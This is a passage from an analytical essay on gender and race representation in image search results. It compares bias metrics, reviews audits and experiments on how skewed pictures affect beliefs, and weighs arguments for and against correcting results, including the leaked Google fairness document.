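where W is the number of pictures of women and M the number of pictures of men. They then average the values over all the queries. The formula gives 0 when the numbers are equal and 1 when everyone shown has the same gender. It has no place for a workforce figure or for anything else about the world, so an engineer who sets out to minimise AbsBias has chosen equal shares. Kong and colleagues make the choice openly. They reject matching the proportions in the dataset because the people who collected it may have introduced biases.

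Another common measure does have a place for a baseline. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, define the Skew of a set of results as

Skew = the largest value of |ln(share in results / reference share)| over all groups

and average it over queries. The logarithm treats halving and doubling alike, since both give 0.69. A value of 0 means that every group has exactly its reference share. Their reference is each group's share of the dataset they search, but the same formula works with a workforce or a census.

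Suppose a search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures, 11 of them of women, and women hold 27% of CEO jobs. For women, the result is ln(0.11/0.27) = −0.90, and for men it is ln(0.89/0.73) = 0.20. The larger absolute value is 0.90. The table adds two other possible result pages and two other references.

| Women in 100 results | AbsBias | Skew against a 27% workforce | Skew against a pool with 11% women | Skew against equal shares |
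|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.51 |
| 27 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 0 |

Each of the three pages gets a perfect score in at least one column. A company could publish a score of 0 for the page with 11 women while its critics published 0.78, and both would be correct. A claim that a method "reduces bias" in image search therefore means little unless readers know what the results were compared with.

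The name of a measure doesn't always show which standard it uses. Zhao and colleagues also test image generators, which have no pool of pictures to serve as a reference, and there they define "Skew" differently. They generate ten pictures for each occupation, take the share that shows whichever gender is more common, and average this over occupations. The best possible value is 50%, so this version uses equal shares as its standard. The generator Stable Diffusion XL scored 83%.

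AbsBias gives the same 0.60 to a page with 80 women as to a page with 20, so it can't show which way the results lean. Skew has no finite value when a group with a reference share is missing from the page, as small groups often will be. Neither formula accounts for order, so a page with 50 men in the first 50 places and 50 women below them would score a perfect 0 against equal shares.

### What audits of occupations found

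Most of the evidence on real search engines concerns jobs, because workforce figures are available for comparison. The three main audits ran between 2013 and about 2020, so their findings are historical, not a description of Google today.

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google results for each of 96 occupations in late July 2013. Three crowd workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label or, as with "hairdresser", mostly showed workers with their clients. For the remaining 45, they compared the gender split in the pictures with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and looked for two kinds of skew.

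Women were underrepresented in the pictures overall. In an occupation where half the workers were women, about 45% of the pictures showed women (confidence interval 39% to 48%). The pictures also seemed to exaggerate each job's imbalance, showing even more men in jobs done mostly by men and even more women in jobs done mostly by women. A curve that bends towards the extremes fitted the data somewhat better than one that doesn't, but the evidence for this effect was weaker (p = 0.06). The two effects added up in jobs dominated by men but roughly cancelled out in jobs dominated by women, where the results came close to the real proportions.

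Their second study examined how the pictures portrayed people. Crowd workers rated the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each occupation on adjectives such as "professional", "competent" and "provocative". They rated pictures of the job's majority gender as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and as less inappropriate. The ratings don't show whether the pictures of the minority gender were worse, as with the caricatures of female construction workers, or whether the raters thought less of anyone who didn't fit the stereotype.

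In 2018 Pew Research Center used software to estimate the gender of people in more than 10,000 image search results for 105 occupations. Women made up 40% of the people shown and 46% of the people employed in those jobs. Compared with their share of workers, women were underrepresented in 57% of the jobs and overrepresented in 42%. Much of the shortfall came from ten jobs, in which women's share of the people shown was on average 33 points below their share of workers. The first picture with a woman appeared in position 3.7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the first with a man.

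Kay's team had found that image search exaggerated gender imbalances in jobs, but the Pew researchers found that it understated them. One gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but made up at least 80% of the people shown in only 21% of the searches. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in pictures of plumbers. For truck drivers the figures were 6% and 15%.

Software errors may account for some of this diversity. The software agreed with human coders on 88% of a sample of the actual search pictures. If it mistook men for women as often as women for men, a page on which 2% of the people were women would appear to have nearly 14%, because there are so many more men to misclassify. Such errors pull every result towards an even split. They could explain why the searches looked less segregated than the jobs, but not why they showed too few women overall, since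 the same errors would have made that shortage look smaller. The two teams also studied different jobs five years apart, so the search results themselves may have changed. The shortage of women is the more reliable finding because both teams found it using different methods.

Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated Kay's comparison with the 2020 workforce and added race. For a job that was 50% women, the image results were 42% women. For a job that was 22% people of colour, their share of the US workforce, the results were 16% people of colour. They saw little improvement on gender since Kay's study.

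Which of these two gaps is larger depends on the measure. The gender gap is larger in percentage points, at 8 compared with 6 for race. The race gap is larger when Skew is measured against the workforce, at 0.32 compared with 0.17 for gender, because 16 is a smaller fraction of 22 than 42 is of 50. The race gap is also larger under AbsBias, applied to white people and people of colour as the two groups, at 0.68 compared with 0.16 for gender, but most of the 0.68 would remain even if the results matched the workforce.

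### Queries that don't name a job

Few people search for occupations, so audits of occupation queries cover only a small part of image search. The query "person" has no corresponding workforce to compare results with, and the population and equal shares both imply that about half the people shown should be women. This makes "person" a clearer test of gender skew than "CEO".

*Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2021 test in which 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and California searched for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. The analysis covered only pictures with exactly one face. For "person", Google showed about as many women as men. Bing and Yandex showed fewer women, and Baidu showed more. For "intelligent person", the share of women on Google fell to about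 30%.

The odds ratios in that study make the skew look larger than it is. For "intelligent person" on Google, the split was about 30% women to 70% men, or 0.43 women for every man. The reported ratio, 0.19, is the square of that and looks like five men for every woman. Taking the square root of the other ratios gives roughly 32% women for "person" on Bing, 17% on Yandex and 68% on Baidu, which are still large differences. All the queries were in English, so the figures for Baidu and Yandex are weak evidence of what most of their users see.

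Ulloa and colleagues suggest that Google had corrected the obvious query and left the rest alone. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would also fit if web pages simply paired "intelligent" with pictures of men. No census counts intelligent people by gender, so anyone who calls 30% a skew has to assume either that the shares should be equal or that neither sex is more intelligent. The second assumption is a factual claim, and it justifies a 50% baseline better than a mere preference for balance does.

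Gleason and colleagues used a browser extension to record the image searches of 643 US residents on Google and Bing between August and December 2020. Among 54,070 different queries, they identified 1,481 open-ended people queries, about 3%. Over 30% of these concerned fashion. In August 2022, the researchers ran the searches again and had crowd workers label the faces in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries.

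The gender mix did not differ detectably from the census figure on either engine, but the people pictured tended to look young. More than 80% of the pictures showed people who looked 40 or younger, and in 11 of 15 categories the average age was significantly below the US median of 38.9. One of those 11 categories was children, where a low average age is expected.

Gleason and colleagues had no figures for the skin tones of Americans, so they compared the image results with the midpoint of the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The most common rating was 2, about two thirds of the pictures fell between 1 and 3, and every category was significantly lighter than the midpoint of 5.5. But that midpoint doesn't represent any population, and in a country where most people are white, results that matched the population might well average below it. The finding shows that darker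 skin was rare in the results, but not whether it was rarer than in the United States. The raters, who were mostly light-skinned themselves, also agreed with each other much less on skin tone than on gender or age.

The same data show which users add demographic terms to their searches. Black participants used the word "Black" in roughly 10% of their searches for people, compared with about 1% for other participants. Men were slightly more likely than women to add words such as "men". Participants were more likely to include a demographic term when refining a search than when starting one. Gleason and colleagues infer that some users have to add such words to find people like themselves. The sample included only 49 Black participants, and some may have been looking for something specific from the start. Still, the findings suggest the searchers themselves as another baseline, since a page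 that matches the national population could still serve a tenth of its users badly.

Politics is a rare case where the baseline is a complete list. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched Google Images for the names of all 5,883 candidates in the Swiss federal elections of October 2023, first about three weeks before the vote and again about one week before. Women made up 42.5% of the candidates, but 38.7% of the people pictured in the first round and 39.1% in the second. Although each search named one candidate, the pictures often included other people. Searches for female candidates returned about equal numbers of women and men, while searches for male candidates returned on average about one more man than woman.

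The gap of three or four points is small but unusually reliable, because nobody can dispute who was on the ballot. A critic could still object to using the candidate lists as the baseline, since parties draw them up. Against an even split, the gap is about 11 points. Most of that larger gap comes from the lists themselves, and it is hard to see how Google could close it without showing people who weren't running.

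### Keep the stereotype, match reality or balance

The baseline an engineer measures results against can differ from the target they aim for. For example, they can compare results with the workforce and still aim for an even split. Kay and colleagues set out three designs for a search engine, each with a different target, and declined to choose between them.

The stereotype design keeps or increases the exaggeration in the results. Because the results were already somewhat exaggerated, leaving them unchanged is one version of this design. Participants in the experiments gave higher ratings to results that matched the stereotype of a job, and the design gives more choice to someone who wants a picture that audiences will instantly read as "nurse". However, it may lead people to see occupations as more segregated than they are.

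The reality design matches the results to the workforce. In 2013 this would have meant small changes for most jobs, and Kay and colleagues expected little effect on how people rated the results, as long as the added pictures looked professional. This design is the easiest of the three to defend to a sceptic, because its standard is a published statistic. But it works only for queries that have such a statistic, which excludes most of what Gleason and colleagues found people searching for. It also means showing very few male nurses and very few female plumbers until the workforce changes.

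The balanced design moves every occupation to equal shares, or closer to them. This changes little for a job that is already mixed. For plumbers, going by the 2018 figures, equal shares would mean showing women 25 times as often as they occur in the trade. Kay and colleagues expected ratings to fall at first, and to recover over the years if the pictures changed what people believed about who does these jobs. Ratings could recover because the pictures helped draw more women into plumbing, gradually making the results accurate. They could also recover because the results misled people into believing that half of all plumbers are women, while the trade stayed as it was.

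## The argument that skewed results cause harm

The balanced design rests on the hope that pictures can change what people believe about who does a job. If they can, a skewed page of results may also do damage, and that is the main argument for correcting the results of open-ended people queries. It has five steps:

1. The results are skewed.
2. Seeing them changes what people believe or choose.
3. The change harms someone.
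4. The search engine can prevent the harm at an acceptable cost.
5. So the search engine should prevent it.

The audits of occupations support the claim that results are skewed, at least for women and with the workforce as the baseline. Testing whether seeing such results changes people's minds takes experiments, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how much people already know.

### How far eight pictures move an estimate

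Kay and colleagues asked Americans recruited online what percentage of the workers in an occupation were women. To disguise their purpose, they also asked how much education the job needed, whether it was growing and how prestigious it was. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight pictures for the occupation, varying how many showed women, and repeated the questions. They don't report how many people took part.

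With everything in percentages, the model they fitted to the answers is

second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first estimated 30% would estimate about 33% after seeing two women among the eight pictures, and about 37% after seeing six. Both estimates are above 30% because people who start with a low figure tend to give a somewhat higher one the second time, whichever pictures they see. Only the difference between the two estimates, 3.5 points before rounding, is due to the pictures.

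Ulloa and colleagues describe the 7% weight in this model as a shift of about 7% in people's perceptions, but a viewer's estimate of women's share of a job would shift by seven percentage points only if a page of men were replaced with a page of women. Real skews are much smaller. In 2018 the share of women in the pictures for "chief executive" was 18 points below their share of the job, which by this model would lower a viewer's estimate by 1.3 points. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, whose pictures showed 45% women on average, the estimate would fall by about a third of a point. Given the standard error, the true weight could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, but even 12% would lower the estimate for chief executives by only about two points.

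People's first estimates also followed the actual workforce figures fairly closely, with those figures explaining 72% of the variation in the estimates (an R² of 0.72). This is some evidence that people have sources of information other than Google Images, but the image results tracked the workforce closely too, so people who had learned everything they knew from Google Images would also have had a high R². A high R² also doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because it measures how closely they follow a straight line. People who put every job ten points too low could still have a high R².

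Small effects might add up. Cultivation theory, developed to study television, predicts that what people see on the screen gradually shapes their beliefs about the world. If each viewing closed 7% of the remaining gap between a person's belief and the search results, and the belief didn't drift back between viewings, ten viewings would close about half of the original gap. But Kay and colleagues tested only one viewing. Their two-week wait came before participants saw the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day or whether it accumulates.

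The effect extends beyond ordinary jobs to politics. According to *How Search Engines Reinforce Who We See as “Political”*, people who saw skewed Google image results gave lower estimates of how many politicians belong to the underrepresented groups.

### Trades that few people have heard of

Kay's participants already had a rough idea of who becomes a nurse or a plumber. To avoid this, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose four trades unfamiliar to most Americans: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary. They showed 130 people in the United States what looked like Google's image results for each trade. Some pages had nine men for every woman, roughly the mix the researchers had found when they searched for "person" from Hungary and Turkey. Others had equal numbers, which was roughly what they had found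 from Iceland and Finland.

Before seeing any pictures, most participants guessed that someone in each trade was more likely to be a man. Afterwards they guessed a woman 31% of the time for trades with a male-dominated page and 58% for trades with an even page. They then chose between photographs of two job applicants, one man and one woman. The reported test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after a male-dominated page and 64% after an even one. In another experiment, with 128 people, participants also chose women more often after pages with 70% women than after pages with 90% men.

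The 25-point difference in hiring is not comparable with Kay and colleagues' results, though it looks far more serious. Kay's participants gave a percentage, whereas Vlasceanu and Amodio's had to pick a man or a woman, so someone whose private estimate moved from 49% to 51% would switch their answer. They also had almost no other information, since they didn't know the trade and saw a photograph of each applicant instead of a CV. Vlasceanu and Amodio call the work a proof of concept and accept that real decisions are often more complex.

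But people often search for something because they know little about it. A 12-year-old who looks up "actuary" may be more like these participants than Kay's.

It is also odd that the even pages led people to choose the woman well over half the time. Perhaps women in an unfamiliar trade stood out, or participants guessed what the study was about. Either way, showing equal numbers of men and women doesn't guarantee that viewers will expect equal numbers.

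For the same paper, Vlasceanu and Amodio's assistants searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language, from 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 in November. The first 100 results tended to show more men in countries that did worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality. The correlation was about 0.5 both times, so inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. The researchers propose a cycle in which society and search results shape each other. The correlation fits that idea, but it would look the same if the results reflected society without influencing anyone. Countries that share a language also share many web pages, so the 52 countries don't provide 52 independent tests.

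### Pictures compared with words

For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group looked up occupations in Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, while another used Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Each participant rated how strongly they associated 22 occupations, drawn from a list of 54, with women (−1) or men (1).

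People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among people who had searched for pictures. Searching for text made no measurable difference compared with searching for apples. A writer can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, which is hard to do in a photograph. The team had already found this effect in an earlier experiment with a nearly identical design, so the result has been replicated once, by the same team.

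The experiment compared pictures with words, though, not a skewed page of results with a corrected one. A rating further from zero also isn't necessarily less accurate, since someone who comes to associate dressmaking more strongly with women may have learned something true.

Age gives a better test of accuracy. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and working men, but the women in Google's pictures looked younger than the men. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men looked older in the pictures.

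In the experiment that followed, which 459 Americans completed, those who searched for pictures of occupations uploaded one for each, labelled the gender of the person in it and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

That figure probably overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose the pictures themselves. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female could pick a young woman to represent it. Compared with a control group that had searched for unrelated things, age estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of 2.4 years. But within the control group, people who thought of an occupation as female already put its average age 2.15 years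 lower than those who thought of it as male. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is the most useful estimate of what the pictures added.

Guilbeault and colleagues also connect these beliefs with hiring. People tended to think that younger workers should be hired for the occupations they associated with women. But the people who gave these ideal hiring ages were in the control group and had seen no pictures of the occupations. The correlation suggests why a false belief about age might matter at work, but it doesn't show that image search changes whom anyone would hire.

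None of this shows a lasting change in beliefs. The longest follow-up in these experiments was three days, in a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues. The study used an implicit association test, which measures whether people sort words faster when "men" shares a key with science and "women" with the liberal arts than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and the team treats these results as only suggestive. Immediately after the task, people who had searched for pictures showed a stronger association than the control group, but not clearly stronger than people who had searched for text (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the picture group still differed significantly from the control group. This hints that some of the effect persists, but three days is too short to show whether it influences careers, which develop over years.

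### False beliefs about the world

If skewed pictures do shift beliefs a little, the simplest account of the harm is that they mislead people about the world. A manager who thinks that one chief executive in ten is a woman, when the real figure is more than one in four, may see a female candidate as a greater risk than she is. A student may rule out a job because she underestimates how many women already do it.

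This account supports matching the results to reality and going no further, since pictures that match the workforce don't misinform people about its mix. It also applies when the pictures are more balanced than the job. In 2018, for example, women were more common in the pictures of plumbers than in the trade. If false beliefs about the workforce were the only harm that counted, Google would have had a reason to show fewer women plumbers.

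Someone who finds that conclusion absurd must have another harm in mind.

### Accurate pictures that put people off

A page of male plumbers may discourage a girl from becoming a plumber even if she already knows that almost all plumbers are men. Kay and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's expectations about their own abilities influenced the careers they aimed for, and people came to behave as others expected them to. If image results shape these expectations, even results that match the workforce's actual gender balance help to preserve that balance.

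Some evidence supports this argument. In the second study of *An Image of Society*, Metaxa and colleagues showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in the field. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the participants' own gender and race. A page that seems neutral to one user can therefore feel unwelcoming to another, and an average over all users may hide this difference. In *Gender-Inclusive Design*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested two web pages for an introductory computer science course that had the same content but looked different. The page that people perceived as masculine negatively affected the young women who saw it, though this experiment tested page design rather than the people shown in image results. Neither study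 tracked what participants later studied or did.

If accurate results discourage people, matching reality won't help, and the engine would have to show more women plumbers than there are. But the argument relies on pictures shaping beliefs about who does a job, and to the extent that they do, a page that is half women gives people a false belief about plumbing. By Kay's model, raising the share of women in the pictures from 10% to 50% would raise a viewer's estimate by 2.8 points. That error is small, but so are the errors that skewed results cause, and it would be inconsistent to count only one. Overestimating the number of women can also do harm. A young woman may enter a trade expecting female colleagues who aren't there, and voters who think a trade is already mixed may see no need to fund training for women.

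A sense of belonging may depend on seeing that some women do the job, rather than on how many seem to do it. If so, two or three pictures of competent women near the top of the page might encourage a girl as much as ten would, with less loss of accuracy. It isn't clear from the experiments how many are enough. Better portrayals may also help. Replacing a sexualised caricature of a female construction worker with a photograph of a woman at work makes the page more accurate without changing the number of women shown.

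### Can an accurate result wrong anyone?

Guilbeault and colleagues begin their 2025 paper with a long-running dispute among psychologists about whether common stereotypes are true. Some researchers hold that stereotypes wouldn't spread so widely unless they captured something observable, and others hold that they are often exaggerated or illusory. Image search offers evidence for both sides. López Martín, Cao and Banaji (2019), in *Gender Distributions in Google Image Search Results*, found that the share of women in the pictures reflected actual statistics as well as people's beliefs. But the census figures don't support the idea that working women are younger than working men. As Guilbeault and colleagues point out, a stereotype can also include a judgement, such as that one group is superior to another, and no statistic can make that accurate.

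So some results that are skewed relative to equal shares accurately reflect the workforce. People disagree on the moral question of whether a page of such results can wrong anyone.

One view is that an accurate result can't wrong anyone. If 28% of chief executives are women and the results page shows 28%, then boards, employers and the institutions that trained the candidates caused the shortage and should remedy it. The search engine only reflects it. People who want to change the figure also need to know it, and a page with equal numbers of men and women would hide it from them. An accurate result may still hurt people, but it doesn't wrong them, just as a doctor doesn't wrong a patient by giving an accurate diagnosis.

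Some argue that an accurate page can still wrong people, because the engine chooses 20 pictures from thousands of genuine ones and that choice can be unfair. The mugshots returned for "three black teenagers", for example, were real photographs. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020) makes the same point about software that labels photographs, whose labels can be both correct and biased. If a program labels a male senator "official" and a female senator "hairstyle", both labels are true, but the program has treated the two senators differently.

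A second argument starts from the claim in *Search Engine Gender Bias* (2021) that search results can reinforce inequality in jobs and leadership, as well as people's views of it. On this view, the workforce figure is partly a product of past exclusion, and a company shares some of the blame if it knowingly helps to preserve that figure when it could easily avoid doing so.

The third is that leaving a group out is an insult even if it changes nobody's beliefs. Kay and colleagues cite research on television according to which exclusion can imply that a group is "unimportant, inconsequential, and powerless". A Black family that searches for "family" and finds no Black families has this complaint.

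The argument from selection is sound, but it doesn't justify equal shares. A page that matches the workforce and shows men and women in comparable settings largely satisfies it. The argument from responsibility depends on how much accurate pictures discourage people, which researchers have barely measured. The argument from insult avoids that uncertainty and also applies to queries such as "couple", which have no workforce to match. But a page of 20 pictures always leaves out many groups, so anyone making this argument must explain which absences are insulting. A group's total absence across many queries is more plausibly insulting than a share of 28%.

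Someone could believe that accurate results wrong nobody and still want a company to make them less skewed. People often have reason to prevent a harm that they didn't wrongfully cause, if they can do so without giving up much.

### What prevention costs

Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are more images of men online, but that there are ample images of both women and men for every occupation in the 2024 study. A search engine could therefore change the mix for those occupations using existing images.

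Correcting the skew may, however, make the results seem worse to the searcher. Kay and colleagues tested this by making up to seven versions of the results for each occupation, including all men, all women, equal numbers, the proportions on Google and the proportions in the workforce. Each participant saw one version per occupation and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the pictures matched the search term. People gave higher ratings to pages with more men for jobs that men dominate, and to pages with more women for jobs that women dominate.

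How much a correction lowers ratings therefore depends on its target. For a job with 10% women, going from 10% to 50% women on the page would roughly halve the odds of a higher rating under the fitted model. For a job that is half women, going from 45% to 50% would make almost no difference. Matching the workforce would lower ratings only slightly in most cases because the pictures are already close to it. Equal shares would lower ratings most in the jobs where they would change the page most, which are also the jobs where someone worried about discouragement would most want them.

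These ratings may measure the stereotype itself. People asked how well a page matches "plumber" will consult their own idea of a plumber, so a low rating may only show that the correction has challenged that idea. Ulloa and colleagues cite evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that a page is fair. Even so, a corrected page can be less useful for a legitimate purpose, such as a teacher's search for a picture that six-year-olds will instantly recognise as a nurse.

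Open-ended queries about people made up only about 3% of the distinct queries in one American sample, but Google handles so many searches that even a tiny effect per search could matter in total. Scale also multiplies the drawback of correction, since every searcher who sees a corrected page sees one that may suit them slightly less. Deciding whether correction is worthwhile therefore requires judging how many slightly less useful pages to accept for a slightly more accurate belief or a slightly stronger sense of belonging. That judgement hardly matters for corrections that bring results closer to the makeup of the workforce, because they inconvenience searchers so little, but it matters a great deal for corrections that go further, and the experiments can't settle it.

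## The objection that correction imposes an outside standard of fairness

If experiments can't settle how far a correction should go, someone has to decide, and at present the company that runs the search engine does. Some people object to the company making that decision even though they share its aims.

Critics can argue that correction imposes an outside standard of fairness on search results. Suppose someone searches for "CEO" and the company wants women to make up half of the people on the page. The searcher didn't mention gender, and the thousands of indexed pictures of chief executives don't determine how many women and men to show, so the figure must come from the company. The company's view of who ought to appear then shapes what people see, although they didn't ask for it and may not know about it.

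The conservative writer Hirschauer (2019) warned that an engine that stops reflecting reality becomes "little more than a canvas for the biases of its programmers". People of any politics could raise this objection, even against a good target. If a company's owners believed that women are happier at home and therefore removed the few female executives from its image results, most supporters of correction would protest that nobody had asked for the owners' opinion. If they add that their own target is fair and the owners' isn't, they are relying on a view of fairness that the searcher may not share, as the critic says they do.

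The critic assumes that if the company set no target, the query and the available images alone would determine the search results. The critic also assumes that setting a target is a fundamentally different kind of choice from those a search engine makes anyway, and that it is wrong for the company to set one without asking users.

### Could an engine just return what people ask for?

A search engine could come close to relying on the query alone for "white couple", because the words rule out most wrong answers. For "CEO", thousands of pictures are correct, so something besides the query has to determine which ones appear. Without a demographic target, small differences in score determine this, and the searcher didn't ask for the resulting mix either.

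Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, made a similar point using pets. In June 2019 testimony printed in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 116-572*, he imagined a program that selects pictures of pets and asked how many should show cats and how many dogs. The program could match the ratio of cats to dogs in pictures on the web, in searches, or among animals registered in America. Wolfram saw no ultimate "right answer", although an operator can impose one.

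A critic might reply that the pictures on the web are the natural choice because the company adds nothing of its own. But a random sample of matching web pictures would include many duplicates, thumbnails and blurred snapshots, and few people would want to use it. To rank some pictures above others, the company's engineers have to decide what makes a picture better.

Scholars have long held that a search engine cannot rank pages without making choices, though they have disagreed about how much this should worry anyone. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2000 that search engines systematically gave some sites more prominence than others, and feared that popular and wealthy sites would benefit. In 2006 the law professor Eric Goldman agreed that engines were biased, but defended the bias as the editorial judgement that makes results useful. James Grimmelmann, another law professor,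 argued in 2010 that proposals for "search neutrality" are incoherent, because the purpose of ranking is to prefer some pages to others.

Google makes such choices constantly. Karan Bhatia, then its vice president for government affairs, told senators that the company ran more than 650,000 experiments in 2018 and made over 3,200 changes to search (*Testimony of Karan Bhatia*, 2019). In later written answers, he said that while a crisis is developing, Google's systems give authoritative sources more weight than recent pages or even exact matches for the words typed (*Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*). Campaign for Accountability (2019), a watchdog group, contrasted Google's answers to the Senate with a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that the company had used blacklists and "algorithm tweaks" since the early 2000s.

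### Choosing what is relevant and choosing who should be visible

The critic can reasonably reply that a search engine's need to choose what is relevant doesn't entitle the company to choose who ought to be visible. When Google prefers established news sources after a shooting, it is trying to help the searcher, who presumably wants to know what happened, but a company that shows more female executives to change how society thinks about leadership is pursuing its own aim.

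Google has publicly accepted something like this distinction. When Senator Ted Cruz asked whether Google's search engine promotes or demotes pages according to their social value or desirability, Bhatia replied that its algorithms don't use those factors. Wolfram told the senators that if he ran a company that selects content automatically, he wouldn't want to be a moral arbiter for the world.

The referee comparison shows that some choices need a better justification than others, but it doesn't rule out every change to the mix of people. A company might vary the people on a page for the searcher's sake, either because it can't tell which kind of picture the searcher needs or because it wants to avoid giving a false impression of a job. The company's reason therefore matters more than whether the number of women goes up. The critic has little to complain about if the searcher's own purposes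 explain the change, but is right that the standard comes from outside if the company's only reason is the effect on society.

### Does matching reality escape the objection?

Workforce figures are as much an outside standard for image results as an equal split is. Neither the query nor the pictures contain them, so an engineer would have to take them from a government table and adjust the page to fit. Many critics would still accept a page that matched the workforce, because they see it as appealing to truth and not to anyone's idea of fairness.

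Critics also can't demand both that a search engine return what it finds and that it reflect reality, because the two can conflict. In 2018, a page showing 20 chief executives would have had two women if it matched the share in Google's image results, and five or six if it matched the share in the workforce. Hirschauer wants search engines to reflect reality faithfully, and by that standard Google should have added women.

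Correcting search results to match the facts still has an advantage over correcting them to match someone's ideal. People who disagree about how many chief executives should be women can look up how many are, and hardly anyone searches for "CEO" hoping to form a false belief. Searchers therefore have less reason to resent a correction towards the facts, though the company would still have to choose which chief executives to count.

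A company that shows ten women among 20 pictures of executives hasn't claimed that half of all executives are women, although some viewers may draw that conclusion. This makes a balanced page less dishonest than a false statistic, but it also weakens the complaint that a page with two women misinforms people.

### Search as a mirror

Google often responds to complaints by saying that its results reflect the web. Bhatia testified that its search engine and platforms "reflect the online world that is out there", and the company has explained its "white couple" results in much the same way. This is a largely fair explanation of what caused the results, since Google didn't write the captions, but it is a weaker defence of leaving them alone. In the same testimony, Bhatia described Google's job as delivering the most relevant and authoritative information, which involves judging sources as well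 as reflecting them. Google also acted against the antisemitic "Jewish baby strollers" pictures, even though they reflected fairly accurately what the web had paired with that phrase.

The same metaphor can serve the case for correction. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024), who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, describes AI as a mirror that reflects just and unjust patterns in society, and the worldviews of the people who build it. Although she writes, as a critic might, that engineers who add fairness constraints to a model "seek to warp the mirror", she argues that even a perfect mirror would only show people their society. They would still have to work out what a fair society looks like.

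Xiang separates predictions from decisions. A program that only has to predict whom the police will arrest again does better if it reproduces the patterns in past arrests, including unfair ones. But a fair decision about whom to keep in jail has to separate the crimes people committed from the effects of heavier policing, which may have led to more arrests in some groups. Ranking pictures involves both. Each score is a prediction about relevance, and filling the 20 places on a page is a decision about who appears. A critic can still hold that the decision should follow the predictions, but under Xiang's distinction that is a policy the critic has to defend.

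She also suggests that people should see reducing bias as correcting errors that models already contain. In one of her examples, some health care algorithms used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithms underestimated their needs. Fixing this made the estimates more accurate as well as fairer.

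The health care example supports raising women's share of the "chief executive" pictures from 10% to 28%, because the workforce figure corresponds to the patient's true need. It doesn't support going from 28% to 50%, because no underlying fact makes 50% more accurate. A company that goes that far needs an argument about what the page is for.

Two ideas that Xiang takes from US discrimination law help explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Under the anticlassification view, the law should stop people from treating others differently because of race or sex. Under the antisubordination view, it should dismantle the structures that past discrimination left behind. An engineer violates the first principle by counting the women on a results page and moving some of them up, but may violate the second by leaving a stereotyped page unchanged.

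People who oppose correction often hold the first view, which is also a standard of fairness from outside the query and the pictures. They can fairly say that it demands less, since the company needs no target and no software that sorts strangers by race or sex. But ignoring race when building an engine doesn't prevent race from affecting the results, because, as Xiang points out, a model that never receives information about race can still pick it up from other patterns in the data.

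### The leaked Google document about CEOs

The best-known evidence that Google might impose its own standard is an internal document. Project Veritas, a right-leaning group known for undercover recordings, posted it in June 2019 with other papers on fairness in machine learning. The Washington Times (2019) cautiously described them as papers "identified as" internal Google documents.

The source was Zachary Vorhies, a Google employee who was anonymous at first. He came forward that August with nearly 1,000 more documents, and Project Veritas' *Google “Machine Learning Fairness” Whistleblower Goes Public* quotes him as saying that any full-time employee could have found them by searching for keywords. A reporter at The Next Web checked LinkedIn for some of the employees named in the August files and concluded that the files were probably real. The reporter also warned that Vorhies and Project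 Veritas might have selected the most damaging ones, and that the group had tried to trap journalists with invented stories before.

The Blaze's *Google exec discusses 'preventing the next Trump situation'* (2019) quotes the passage, whose author asks readers to imagine that a Google image search for "CEOs" shows mostly men. The author calls such a page "algorithmic unfairness" even if it shows the world accurately, on the grounds that it strengthens a stereotype about women as leaders.

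In the next lines, which get less attention, the author adds that factual accuracy may affect whether and how Google should respond, and that in some cases "it may be appropriate to take no action". In others, Google might consider how to help society become fairer, either by changing a product or through its wider work on social responsibility. Hirschauer quotes the part about helping society but leaves out the part about taking no action. Cruz said in his written questions that Google would pursue this goal "by manipulating search results", which is his own wording.

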